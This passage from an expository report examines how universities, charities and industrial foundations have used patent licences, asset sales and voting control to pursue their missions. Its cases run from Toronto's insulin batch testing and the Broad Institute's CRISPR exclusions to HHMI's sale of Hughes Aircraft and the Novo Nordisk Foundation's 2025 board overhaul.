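One of the main patents was due to expire on 23 December 1941. After that, a company could have sold insulin in the United States without sending anything to Toronto. The FDA could take a sample from a shipment, test it and go to court, but by then patients might already have injected the rest. The FDA's commissioner asked the organisation that publishes the US Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, to set up a testing laboratory. Its trustees declined and suggested that the FDA certify each lot itself, which required a new law.

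Members of Congress introduced the bill on 16 December, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Both houses had passed it by 19 December, and President Roosevelt signed it on 22 December, the day before the patent expired. The law barred companies from selling any batch of insulin until the FDA had certified it. The agency kept Toronto's system of two tests for each batch and wrote the rules with the manufacturers and the Insulin Committee. By 1956 the certification fees had averaged less than three-tenths of a cent a vial.

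In 1942 Lilly began sending its samples only to the FDA, because it believed it no longer had to submit them to Toronto once the basic patents had expired. Batch certification continued for more than half a century after the patents expired, until Congress repealed it in 1997, as the FDA's *Removal of Regulations Regarding Certification of Drugs* records.

Toronto's conditions bound the drug companies, which could not sell untested insulin while the patents lasted. The university gave up royalties from each applicant it rejected, but it probably lost little because other companies could meet the demand. Lilly had its own reasons to accept testing, since it advertised itself as a maker of standardised, scientific drugs and gained when careless competitors stayed out of the market. The insulin case therefore shows that a licence can enforce a safety rule that most of the industry can accept,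 but it is weaker evidence about a rule that would have cut sales.

Another university patent of the period, held by the Chicago doctors George and Gladys Dick, did lead to lawsuits. It covered the scarlet fever toxin and products made from it. Cassier and Sinding report that the patent holder sued companies that refused the quality controls attached to a licence. These suits are the clearest known cases of a patent owner going to court over a safety condition, and *Dick v. Lederle Antitoxin Laboratories*, decided in 1930, appears to be one of them.

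### Vitamin D and the margarine makers

WARF, the University of Wisconsin's patent foundation, controlled its vitamin D licences in much the same way. Its trustees feared that dishonest manufacturers would use Harry Steenbock's vitamin D process to sell worthless cures. According to an early policy statement posted by WARF (2020), they therefore licensed only foods they considered suitable, set the potency of the products, controlled the advertising and tested samples in the foundation's own laboratory.

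They did not consider margarine suitable. Poor families ate it in place of butter, and their children were the most likely to have rickets. But Wisconsin was a dairy state, and in 1925 its legislature, which funded the university, asked Congress to ban margarine throughout the country. Steenbock transferred his rights to WARF that same year, on the condition that it would not license the process for margarine unless the president of the university agreed.

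This arrangement came to light after WARF sued a California company, Vitamin Technologists, for using the process without a licence. The company lost at trial, but the appeal court held that the patents were invalid. The court's opinion in *Vitamin Technologists v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (Denman, 1944) put WARF's licence receipts up to the end of 1939 at about $7.5 million. It also quoted Steenbock's testimony that none of the American licensees treated margarine because "we have been unsympathetic with those developments".

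WARF asked for a rehearing and gave a safety reason for refusing to license margarine makers. People at the university had feared that these companies would falsely advertise margarine as the equal of butter. In denying the request, Denman noted that WARF already policed its licensees' advertising and had not claimed that margarine makers were more likely to lie than other licensees. In twenty years, WARF had allowed the treatment of margarine only once, when the federal government demanded it during the war. In 1931, the Wisconsin legislature had cited margarine's lack of vitamins as a reason to restrict it. All three judges found the refusal against the public interest and said it would have justified denying WARF an injunction even if the patents had been valid.

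Time's *Storm Over Sunshine D* reported that federal antitrust lawyers accused WARF and its licensees, among them du Pont and Parke, Davis, of using potency rules to limit the vitamin D in enriched bread and milk so that these foods would not compete with regular vitamin D products. According to the government, vitamin D that cost 15 cents to make sold for between $3.35 and $10.80. A maximum potency can protect both patients from an overdose and the market for pills, and an outsider would find it hard to tell from the licence which purpose it served.

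WARF gave up income by refusing to license its patents to margarine makers, so the restriction passes part of the test for a binding safeguard. But it mainly protected the dairy industry. Willingness to lose income is poor evidence of a safety motive when the owner depends on people who want the restriction for other reasons. The court's ruling also came late. US patents then lasted 17 years from grant, and the earliest of Steenbock's three had less than a year left.

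### The Broad Institute's CRISPR licences

CRISPR is a tool for cutting and changing DNA at a chosen place. The Broad Institute, a nonprofit research centre founded by MIT and Harvard, owns some of the main patents on its use in plants, animals and people. In September 2016 it licensed them to Monsanto, then the world's largest seed company, and published the restrictions it imposed. An earlier licence to Editas Medicine, a company developing treatments for people, had its own restrictions.

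*Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* (Rozen) sets out the licence terms for farming, and *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes those for Editas.

| Use | What the licence forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gene drives (farming licences) | Any use of the technology for a gene drive, which spreads a gene through a wild population | No exceptions |
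| Sterile seeds (farming licences) | Making plants whose seeds will not grow, so that farmers must buy new seed each year | Work on plants that are naturally sterile |
| Tobacco (farming licences) | Modifying tobacco plants | Basic research not aimed at selling tobacco, and using the plants to manufacture other products |
| Human germline (Editas) | Changing human embryos, eggs or sperm for any purpose | No exceptions |
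| Animal organs (Editas) | Changing animal cells to create or sell organs for transplant into people | No exceptions |

The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* now applies the germline exclusion across the institute's gene-editing technologies. The institute has signed more than 200 non-exclusive licences for these technologies since 2014. Companies that hold rights from the University of California, Berkeley, the Broad's main rival for the patents, have adopted similar limits. Caribou Biosciences' *Caribou Limited Use Label License*, which binds buyers of products made with the technology, excludes human germline changes and gene drives.

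These exclusions probably cost the Broad little. No company had ever sold sterile seeds, and Monsanto had publicly promised in 1999 not to sell them. Gene drives had no obvious commercial market. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tobacco is the most likely exception, because cigarette companies could have paid well for better plants. Guerrini and colleagues are right in principle that any restriction lowers the value of a licence, but nobody has published a figure for the income the Broad gave up.

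There is no public record of the Broad or Berkeley's licensees suing anyone, or ending a licence, over one of these exclusions. The most serious known violation of the norm behind them came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A Chinese court imprisoned him for practising medicine illegally, but patents played no visible part in stopping or punishing him.

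The exclusions also don't bind many of the people most likely to try something new. The Broad lets academic and nonprofit researchers use its technology without a written licence. This is good for science, but those researchers never sign a contract containing the safety terms.

#### Licensing through private companies

Both the Broad and Berkeley gave private companies wide exclusive rights to develop treatments for people and to grant sublicences. *Patent protection for CRISPR* (Sherkow, 2017) calls this surrogate licensing, because a company takes the university's place in licensing the patents. Contreras and Sherkow (2017) examined these deals in *CRISPR, Surrogate Licensing, and Scientific Discovery*, published in *Science*. Contreras told a reporter that the companies could never fully exploit their rights, which might hold back new therapies (KFF Health News, *Exclusive CRISPR Licenses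 ‘Bottleneck’ Innovation, Legal Experts Argue*).

Their main concern was access, but surrogate licensing also affects safety rules. A university that hands over its licensing no longer chooses each user or sees what each one plans to do. It relies on a company that earns more when it grants more sublicences. A germline ban is simple to write and copy, so it can still bind sublicensees if the original contract requires it in every sublicence. A rule that needs judgement, such as a duty to assess ecological risk case by case, would be much harder to pass down.

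The Broad has since recovered some control over access. Under what it calls its inclusive innovation model, another company can ask to work on a gene that the main licensee is not pursuing. The main licensee then has a set period to start its own programme. If it does not, the Broad may license the other company to work on the gene.

How far any owner's rules reach also depends on who owns the patents. The Broad Institute says in *For journalists* that a company may need licences from both sides. If so, either owner can forbid a use, but a company that needs only one side's patents can ignore the other side's rules. The patent position differs by country and is still changing. For example, Sherkow (2025) reports in *A Bare Hope of a Result* that examiners granted the Berkeley group's earliest application in full after a court defeat that had seemed likely to limit its claims to bacteria and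 similar organisms.

#### Esvelt's plan for gene drives

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, proposed a more ambitious use of patents. In 2014 he worked out how to build a gene drive with CRISPR. Normally a parent passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it, and it can spread through a wild species even if it doesn't benefit the animals. It might wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a single escape from a laboratory could permanently alter a species. Within months, a California laboratory that had reached the idea independently used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety controls.

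Esvelt was a co-inventor on Harvard's patent application for the technique. MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) describes his plan to demand that scientists disclose their experiments before starting them and follow agreed containment procedures. Anyone who refused would have to work on something else. He compared this to software licences that let people use a program only if they keep its code open.

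American patent owners rarely sue academic scientists, a custom the plan required Harvard to break. Sherkow told the magazine that such conditions were lawful but that Esvelt might have to sue people to make them take a licence. Harvard owned the application, so the decision was not Esvelt's alone. Five years later Scheinerman and Sherkow still described the plan as a proposal, and no one is known to have enforced it. Still, it was aimed at the people the Broad's exclusions miss. Esvelt has also argued for keeping companies out of the field altogether for now, in *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology*.

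### Oxford's vaccine and the end of a promise

An owner can easily depart from a licensing policy that it has not yet put into a contract, as the University of Oxford did with its Covid vaccine. In April 2020 the university announced that by default it would offer non-exclusive, royalty-free licences to its Covid inventions for the length of the pandemic, so that manufacturers could supply products free, at cost or at a small margin. At the end of that month it announced a partnership with the drug company AstraZeneca, which received exclusive rights to the vaccine.

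Oxford had good reasons for the change. It had never run trials on tens of thousands of people or supplied the world with a product, and the Gates Foundation, a major funder of vaccines, had urged it to find an experienced partner. Oxford also got AstraZeneca to agree to make no profit during the pandemic and never to profit from sales to poorer countries. AstraZeneca sublicensed the vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, and it and its partners supplied more than two billion doses by the end of 2021, mostly for a few dollars each.

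The exclusive licence still left important decisions to the company. One of its supply contracts, with a Brazilian public health institute, allowed the company to treat the pandemic as over from July 2021. It began taking orders at a profit late that year, while the virus was still spreading widely. South Africa paid the Serum Institute $5.25 a dose, more than twice what the European Union paid. Toronto had limited Lilly's exclusive rights to one year and refused to extend them when Lilly asked for more time. A fixed date is easier to enforce than a promise that lasts as long as a pandemic, particularly if the company helps decide when the pandemic is over.

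Both the promise and the concession concerned access rather than safety, which medicines regulators handled. But Oxford needed no one's consent to depart from its default, and a university that announced it would never license a risky use could drop that policy just as easily when a suitable partner asked.

### Private rules where no regulator exists

Many people object to letting patent owners make such rules. Scheinerman and Sherkow argue that the rules can be antidemocratic, because the public has no say in which uses an owner forbids, and that owners could reverse them quickly. The Broad Institute could do so under its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations*, which provide only that it "may" restrict certain licences. People may also disagree about which values the rules should reflect. In *Bioethics of Patents Licensing*, Ebrahim (2025) wants licences to incorporate bioethical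 principles, aligned with religious law in countries that have it. People who welcome the Broad's ban on germline editing might well reject another owner's rules if they were based on religious law.

Guerrini and colleagues reply that a patent owner can act while society is still deciding what to allow. Only one organisation has to agree, it often understands the invention best, and courts can enforce the terms of its licences, unlike most professional guidelines. The restrictions can last only until the patent expires. Guerrini and colleagues see licences as a complement to public regulation, not a replacement, and they urge owners to publish their restrictions and the reasons for them, as the Broad did.

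Their argument fits insulin well. No government in 1922 had an effective system for checking that a new drug worked or that each batch had the same strength, and people were dying for lack of insulin. British officials openly treated the patent as a substitute for a law they were trying to pass. The argument does little to justify WARF's refusal to license margarine. By the time the case reached the appeal court, a federal regulation allowed manufacturers to add vitamins to margarine, though WARF maintained that the regulation did not cover the direct treatment WARF had refused to license.

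CRISPR falls between the two. Rozen acknowledges that US agencies already oversee many of the issues raised by CRISPR in farming. An agency that approves a gene-edited crop can take public comments, publish its evidence and defend its decision in court, while the Broad has no duty to do any of this. A private rule is easier to justify for gene drives, because they can cross borders and existing laws were not written with them in mind. But a blanket ban in commercial licences also stops a company from using a gene drive to fight malaria in a country whose government supports the attempt.

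Toronto's testing rule outlasted its patents because doctors, manufacturers and the FDA all wanted to keep it, and Congress acted a day before the patents expired. The Broad's first CRISPR patents will start to expire in about 2033. Once they have expired, a company that needs only those patents will no longer have to follow the Broad's ban on gene drives, unless governments have adopted it by then.

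## Selling the asset to fund the mission

A nonprofit that sells its asset no longer has to monitor licensees or depend on how one product or company performs. But it gives up control over the asset, except for any promises the buyer makes in the sale contract. Those promises usually lower the price, because a buyer will pay less for a drug it has to sell cheaply or a machine it may not sell to armies.

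A sale can greatly raise a charity's income even when the asset is already profitable. Suppose a charity owns a company worth $5 billion that needs most of its profit for new factories and pays the charity $50 million a year. If the charity sells the company, invests the proceeds and spends 4% of them each year, it has $200 million a year to spend. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which pays for biomedical research at American universities, did something very similar in 1985 when it sold Hughes Aircraft, a maker of radar, satellites and missiles whose value came largely from its electronics.

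### A charity with one trustee

In 1953 the industrialist Howard Hughes's managers were threatening to resign because he would neither make important decisions nor let them do so. *The Richest Foundation* (Brinkley, 1986) recounts that the US Air Force secretary gave Hughes 90 days to fix the problem or lose his military contracts. On the ninetieth day, Hughes created both the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, and a separate Hughes Aircraft Company. He gave all the company's stock to the charity and made himself its only trustee.

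Hughes had wanted to found a medical research institute since his youth, and a will he wrote in 1925 provided for one. But the 1953 arrangement mostly served his other interests. He took millions in tax deductions for the gift, and HHMI started $18 million in debt. For ten years, most of what it received from Hughes Aircraft went back to Hughes Tool, which he owned himself. HHMI spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year and less than $5 million by the end of 1963.

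The charter gave Hughes complete control. He could appoint a committee to run HHMI and dismiss its members whenever he liked, and only he could name his successor. Brown (1984), in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, found just one entry in the charity's minute book between 1953 and 1968, a minor resolution from 1955. A board of doctors chose the researchers, while Hughes treated the charity as something to bargain with. In the late 1960s, according to Brinkley, he tried to make the charity cover his tool company's losses. He also planned to move it to Las Vegas if the government stopped testing nuclear weapons in Nevada.

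In 1955 the IRS ruled that HHMI was "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". The agency reversed itself in 1957 and recognised HHMI as a charity, less than three months after Hughes lent $205,000 interest-free to Vice President Richard Nixon's brother. Brinkley found no apparent reason for the reversal, though that does not prove the loan caused it.

### The court chooses new trustees

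Hughes's lawyers repeatedly urged him to arrange for a successor. In 1968 the committee that ran HHMI adopted a rule that would have let it choose the next trustees if he did not. Hughes was furious when he found out. He eventually had the rule revoked and forced two of the committee's members to resign. He died in 1976 without naming a successor.

Whoever controlled HHMI would also control Hughes Aircraft, which by 1982 had 64,300 employees and annual sales of $4.4 billion. The surviving committee members claimed control under a similar rule in the 1971 bylaws. Delaware's attorney general sued in 1978, and soon after, the committee amended the charter to abolish the post of trustee. In January 1984 the judge, Grover Brown, ruled that Hughes had probably never approved the 1971 rule. The committee was therefore only a caretaker and had no power to change the charter, so the court would have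 to name the trustees.

The attorney general's office chose four board members, HHMI chose another four, and together they picked a ninth. The nine included the president of the University of Chicago, a former chairman of the chemical company DuPont, a relative of Hughes and one of his long-time employees. Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, also joined the board and became HHMI's first full-time president.

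### The sale and the tax settlement

In January 1985, the new trustees decided that their legal duty of prudence required them to diversify HHMI's investments, the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985) reported. They also faced pressure from the IRS. Since 1969, the law had limited foundations' business holdings, but HHMI had avoided the limit by claiming to be a medical research organisation, a type of charity that had to spend the equivalent of 3.5% of its endowment on research each year. The IRS argued that HHMI spent too little to qualify. If the IRS had won, HHMI would eventually have had to sell Hughes Aircraft anyway.

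General Motors outbid Ford and Boeing for Hughes Aircraft in June 1985 with an offer of about $5.2 billion. It paid $2.7 billion in cash and the rest in a new class of its stock, whose value it guaranteed for three years. The price was nearly 20 times Hughes's 1984 profit, while many of its competitors were worth only 10 to 15 times theirs. General Motors promised to keep the company intact under its existing managers, who had feared that a buyer would break it up. Twelve years later, General Motors sold the defence business to Raytheon. HHMI had no say in that decision, but as a medical research charity it had little reason to want one.

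HHMI settled with the IRS in 1987. According to Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2018), the institute agreed to pay $35 million and to spend $500 million over ten years on top of the required 3.5%.

The figures below come from Brinkley, Wernick and HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). Those for 1975, 1978 and 1988 are total budgets, so they slightly overstate research spending.

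| Year | Spending | Who controlled HHMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Under $45,000 | Hughes |
| 1975 | $4 million | Hughes |
| 1978 | $15 million | The committee, as the attorney general sued |
| 1981 | $18 million | The committee, during the lawsuit |
| 1983 | $56 million | The committee, shortly before the ruling |
| 1986 | Over $180 million (planned) | New trustees, after the sale |
| 1988 | $230 million | New trustees, after the tax settlement |
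| 2025 | $847 million | Their successors |

### What changed HHMI's conduct

HHMI's spending began to rise well before the sale. It nearly quadrupled between 1975 and 1978, once Hughes was no longer there to keep it low. It then tripled between 1981 and 1983, and Brinkley reports that HHMI's officers hoped the increase would help sway the judge. The threat of losing control seems to have influenced them more than decades of intermittent IRS pressure had influenced Hughes.

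The $56 million that HHMI spent in 1983 was only about 1% of what General Motors later paid for Hughes Aircraft. At that price, the 3.5% rule required about $182 million a year, or roughly two thirds of the company's 1984 profit. A defence manufacturer that had to keep investing in new products would have struggled to pay out that much every year. The sale made this spending affordable. It also settled what the endowment was worth, which HHMI and the IRS could dispute until someone put a price on the company. As Fredrickson said in The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson*, "we now know what our endowment is".

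Tax law then helped determine how much HHMI spent. The rule and the settlement together required HHMI, which had an endowment of $5.2 billion, to spend about $232 million a year, and its budget for 1988 was $230 million. So the IRS had become effective, but only after HHMI had trustees who wanted to settle. State officials can also press a rich charity to spend, as Ohio's attorney general did with Battelle, a research institute that had profited from the Xerox patents.

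The change of trustees probably mattered most. If Hughes had sold the company in 1960, he alone would have controlled billions of dollars in cash instead of stock, and the charter would not have required him to spend it on research. The new board could also hold the president to account. Fredrickson resigned in 1987 under pressure from the trustees over financial irregularities, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Donald Sharp Fredrickson* (2024). The same memoir credits him with moving HHMI from clinical research towards basic science and with supporting scientists for much longer, potentially their whole careers.

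### How HHMI treats inventions today

HHMI now has net assets of $27.6 billion. In the year to August 2025 it earned $3.08 billion from investments and only $38 million from intellectual property and other sources, so losing all its licence income would have little effect on its finances.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) employs its scientists, but most of them work in laboratories at universities and hospitals, known as host institutions. Under HHMI's *Intellectual Property Protection and Licensing at Host Institutions*, these scientists assign their inventions to HHMI, which passes them to the host institution. The host then decides whether to patent an invention, chooses the licensees and negotiates the price.

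HHMI keeps a permanent, free right to use every such invention for research worldwide, and it can normally extend that right to other nonprofits and governments. If Yale, for example, gave a company an exclusive licence to an HHMI scientist's discovery, HHMI could still let a laboratory at another university work with it. The host must send HHMI a nearly final draft of each licence. HHMI leaves the fee to the host, but it objects to terms that would oblige its laboratories to share unpublished results with a company. Under HHMI's terms, academic and nonprofit scientists must be able to get research tools free or cheaply, without giving up rights in what they discover with them. These terms would have prevented much of the conflict over WARF's stem cells.

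HHMI also declines to hold shares in companies that license its scientists' inventions, because owning them could create a conflict of interest. If a host accepts shares as payment, the host holds them, votes them and decides when to sell, and HHMI receives only its part of the cash.

HHMI's *Intellectual Property Guide for Host Institutions* (2023) sets out three ways to divide licence income between HHMI and a host, and the contract with each host fixes which one applies. Suppose HHMI's scientists contributed 60% of an invention that earns $1 million after the permitted deductions. Under the proportional method, HHMI receives half of their share, or $300,000. Under the equal method, it receives $500,000, whatever its scientists contributed. Under the third method, the host pays all the patent costs and HHMI receives about $30,000.

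HHMI has its own version of march-in rights. It can require a host to license an invention when public health or safety needs it and the host has not taken effective steps to bring it into use, but HHMI tells hosts that it won't use this power unless a host has clearly failed to make a good-faith effort to find a licensee. The power would have done little for South African patients who could not afford Yale's HIV drug, because Yale had a licensee that was already selling it.

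HHMI goes further with publications. Since 1 January 2026, HHMI's *Immediate Access to Research* has required its scientists to post their major research papers as preprints, public versions that appear before a journal has accepted the work. They must post each preprint by the day they submit the paper to a journal, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they credit the authors. When HHMI decides whether to keep funding a scientist, it reads the latest preprint instead of the journal version. It has also stopped letting laboratories use its money to pay open-access fees at journals that otherwise charge for subscriptions.

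The policy may disadvantage the host institutions. In many countries an inventor cannot patent what is already public, so a university has to file its application before the preprint appears. HHMI can impose the policy because it employs the scientists and does not need the patent income. Its purpose is to spread knowledge, so it loses nothing it needs by letting anyone use a paper as they like.

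### Wellcome's gradual exit

The Wellcome Trust in Britain sold its company in stages. Henry Wellcome, an American who had built a drug business in London, died in 1936 and left all its shares to trustees who were to spend the income on medical research. The Trust was the sole owner until 1986, when it sold about a quarter of the company to the public. In 1992 it cut its holding from nearly three quarters to about 40%, which raised more than £2 billion.

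The Trust sold for much the same reason as HHMI. A handful of drugs produced most of the company's profit, so a patent expiry or an unexpected side effect could have cut the Trust's income sharply. Because the trustees sold in stages, the proceeds did not all depend on the share price on one day. The trustees also kept most of the votes until 1992.

There is little sign that the Trust used its votes to make the company behave differently from its competitors. In 1987, when the Trust still owned about three quarters of it, the company began selling AZT, the first effective HIV drug, for around $10,000 a year. It cut the price after protests, including one by activists who chained themselves inside the New York Stock Exchange. A charity that existed to fund research could defend a high price because the profit would pay for more research, but the patients who needed AZT gained very little from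 the charity's ownership of the company.

In January 1995 the rival drug maker Glaxo offered about £9 billion for Wellcome. Wellcome's managers opposed the bid and looked for another buyer, but the Trust had already promised to accept unless somebody offered more, and no one did. Glaxo soon closed the Wellcome laboratories at Beckenham, south of London, where many of the company's scientists worked. The trustees had used their remaining control to get a good price, and after the sale they could not protect the laboratories.

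The money did a great deal for the Trust's mission. In 1993, the year after the large share sale, the Sanger Centre opened near Cambridge to sequence genomes, with the Trust as its main funder. When the American company Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the human genome and sell access to its data, the Trust sharply increased its funding for the centre within days. Sanger went on to sequence about a third of the human genome and published the results for free. An endowment can therefore help keep a company from controlling important knowledge, as well as pay for research that companies neglect. But other foundations, such as the one behind Novo Nordisk, became very rich without giving up control of their drug companies.

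### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity for people with an inherited disease that damages the lungs, became rich from a drug it never owned. In 2000 it agreed to pay Aurora Biosciences, a San Diego company, about $40 million to search for compounds that could correct the faulty protein behind the disease. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora the next year. The foundation kept funding the work, spending about $150 million in total, and in return received a right to royalties on any resulting drugs.

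The first of these, Kalydeco, went on sale in 2012. It worked very well for the roughly 4% of patients who had a particular mutation, and Vertex charged $294,000 a year for it. In 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights to Royalty Pharma, an investment company, for $3.3 billion, about twenty times the foundation's annual budget. In 2020 the foundation sold a remaining interest for $575 million, with another $75 million possible later. By then Vertex was selling Trikafta, which could help about 90% of patients, for $311,000 a year.

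Many doctors and patients objected to the prices. A group of cystic fibrosis specialists, some of whom had helped develop Kalydeco, protested to Vertex in 2012. Critics also pointed out that donations from patients' families had helped pay for the drug, and that the foundation had a financial interest in a high price. In England, patients waited until 2019 for the health service and Vertex to agree on a price for a second drug, Orkambi, which European regulators had approved four years earlier.

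The foundation replied that Vertex alone set the prices, and that companies would not have worked on a disease with so few patients unless they could expect a good profit. It also said it would spend the proceeds of the sale on research and care. This defence is serious, because Vertex spent far more on the drugs than the foundation did, and a strict price limit might well have driven it away. The University of Toronto was able to put a price clause in its insulin licences, but it was offering companies a treatment that already worked, while the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation was asking a company to search for one.

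The argument is less convincing as a reason for having no price terms at all. The foundation could have asked for a lower price in poor countries, for example, or for a limit that took effect once Vertex had recovered its costs several times over. It is hard to know whether Vertex would have accepted. The foundation had the most bargaining power early on, when few companies were interested in the disease and Aurora needed its money.

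The royalties entitled the foundation to income but gave it no control over prices, so it lost no control by selling them. The sale also removed most of a conflict of interest, because a price cut would afterwards mostly reduce Royalty Pharma's income rather than the foundation's. But the $3.3 billion already reflected the prices investors expected Vertex to charge for years to come. The foundation had therefore received its share of the high prices in advance and could only campaign against them.

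The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation has since put much of the money from the sale toward treatments for patients whom Vertex's drugs do not help. In 2019 it committed $500 million to a search for treatments that would work for everyone with the disease, whatever their mutation. For a charity that exists to cure cystic fibrosis, this search was probably worth more than a small reduction in the price of Kalydeco. A charity founded to keep medicines affordable would have found the same deal much harder to defend.

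### What a safety mission would lose

None of these three organisations needed control of its asset to carry out its main purpose. HHMI could fund biology without owning a missile manufacturer, and the Wellcome Trust could sequence genomes without owning the company that made AZT. When a nonprofit's mission is to fund research, selling the asset can protect that mission well, provided the trustees who receive the money are independent and have to spend it. After the sale, the company's managers and investors have little left to pressure the trustees about.

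A nonprofit whose mission is to make a technology safe can lose the means to do so by selling its patents. If the University of Toronto had sold its American insulin rights to Eli Lilly in 1923, it could have paid for a great deal of diabetes research. But it could not have required Lilly's competitors to send every batch to the university's laboratory, or have refused licences to companies with poor factories. Lilly would have made those decisions, and Toronto could only have published warnings about bad insulin.

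Toronto could have written the testing rule into the sale contract. But to enforce it, the university would have needed much the same powers as its licences gave it, and Lilly would have paid less for the patents. The university would have kept part of its control and continued to argue with the company about how to use that control. A nonprofit that wants to restrain a technology cannot avoid such arguments by selling the asset, because its mission requires it to keep the right to refuse.

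## Foundations that keep control of a company

A nonprofit can raise outside capital and still refuse investors' demands if it sells most of a company's shares but keeps most of the votes. Founders in northern Europe have long done this through industrial foundations, nonprofits that hold a controlling stake in an ordinary commercial company. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of the value of its stock market. One of them has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882.

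A founder usually creates the foundation late in life by giving it the company's stock, and Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The foundation's board generally chooses its own successors, so shareholders cannot vote its members out or sell control to a bidder. At Carlsberg, however, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the foundation's whole board. Board members' pay does not depend on the company's profits, and it averaged a little over $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample.

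Danish law allows an industrial foundation to exist mainly to keep its company going. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, puts the company's continuation and development first, with charitable gifts paid out of the profit that remains. The company's survival is therefore part of the foundation's mission, whereas a foundation with a safety mission might have to let its company shrink.

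### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, the best-known industrial foundation, grew out of the University of Toronto's insulin patents. In 1922 Toronto's Insulin Committee gave the Danish physiologist August Krogh the right to make insulin in Scandinavia, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. The foundation now controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the obesity drug Wegovy. It holds its investments through a company called Novo Holdings, whose *Annual Results 2025* puts the stake in Novo Nordisk at 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes.

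The two figures differ because the company has two classes of stock. Each A share carries ten times the votes of a B share, and the foundation holds all the A shares, which do not trade. Out of every 100 shares, the foundation owns about 24 A shares and 4 B shares, and other investors own 72 B shares. That gives the foundation 244 votes out of 316, or 77%. It could keep control with much less of the capital, since 10 A shares out of every 100 would carry 100 votes against 90 for the B shares.

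According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership* page, its charter requires it to keep a majority of the votes in Novo Nordisk, and it has also decided to hold at least 25.5% of the capital. This ties its wealth to one company. BioSpace reports that Novo Holdings' assets fell 34% in 2025, which Novo Holdings attributed to the drop in Novo Nordisk's market value. HHMI and the Wellcome Trust sold their companies partly to avoid such a loss. The Novo Nordisk Foundation still committed DKK 11.8 billion (about $1.8 billion) to grants and philanthropic investments in 2025.

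#### The new board of 2025

In October 2025 the foundation used its votes to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board. The company had led the market for obesity drugs, but its growth had slowed and its share price had fallen sharply. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its directors had proposed adding a few new members while keeping some continuity, and that the foundation wanted a larger change. The chair, the vice chair and five independent directors decided to leave. Shareholders elected four replacements on 14 November, 24 days later. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chairs the foundation.

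Other shareholders could do little about it. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that some protested over the company's governance. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, said it would abstain from the board vote and gave no reason (Reuters, *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote*, 2025).

The foundation also set aside its own policy. A year earlier, its website had described an arm's-length relationship with Novo Nordisk, in which it nominated two directors and supported the appointment of a chair independent of the foundation. No outsider had the power to enforce that policy. The duty to keep a majority of the votes is much harder to remove, because a Danish foundation needs permission from its public supervisory authority to change its charter. In *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026), the chair of the Carlsberg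 Foundation said that she would never do what Sørensen had done, and that the dispute had reinforced her foundation's opposite approach.

The episode is strong evidence that a foundation with 28% of the capital can remake a company's board within weeks. But the foundation used this power to make the company more competitive. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said Sørensen would serve for two or three years, help the managers restore growth and find a successor. It also backed their existing restructuring plan. The company's workforce fell from about 78,500 in November 2025 to 68,800 in March 2026.

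The Novo Nordisk Foundation had the votes to insist on lower insulin prices, but for years Novo Nordisk raised its American list prices much as Eli Lilly did. In March 2023 the company announced cuts of up to 75%, two weeks after Lilly had announced similar cuts and less than a year before a change in federal rebate rules would have made high list prices costly to keep. The foundation's stated purposes did not require it to act sooner.

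### What the statistics measure

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence on how foundation-owned companies behave. It compares 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012, excluding financial companies and very small ones. It tests every difference except survival with regressions that control for size, profitability and industry.

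| Outcome | What it measures | Foundation-owned companies compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable ownership | How much the largest owner's stake varied | Standard deviation 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Manager turnover | Top managers who left in a year | 0.07 fewer per company, after adjustment |
| Equity | Share of assets not financed by debt | 52% against 42% |
| Long-termism index | Nine accounting measures of investment, employment and finance, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.48 against 0.46 |
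| Survival | Chance of lasting beyond 40 years without closing or being absorbed | 30% against 10% |

The difference in survival is large, but part of it follows from how the study defined survival. A company that disappeared in a merger counted as a failure, and many foundations' charters forbid them to give up control. The study therefore partly measures whether foundations obeyed that rule. They did, which matters for any mission that depends on keeping control, but the result does not show how they used that control.

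The difference in the long-termism index is small and comes mostly from cautious finance. Among larger companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on the investment part of the index. Foundations were also less patient with losses than families were, as top managers were more likely to leave a foundation-owned company than a family-owned one after a year of losses.

Most studies of these companies have looked at accounting performance, as Block (2020) notes. An earlier study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, used share returns and Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Hansmann and Thomsen's review of the Danish work finds foundation-owned companies roughly as profitable as others. This is surprising, because economists would expect directors to run a company badly if nobody could remove them and they gained nothing from higher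 profits.

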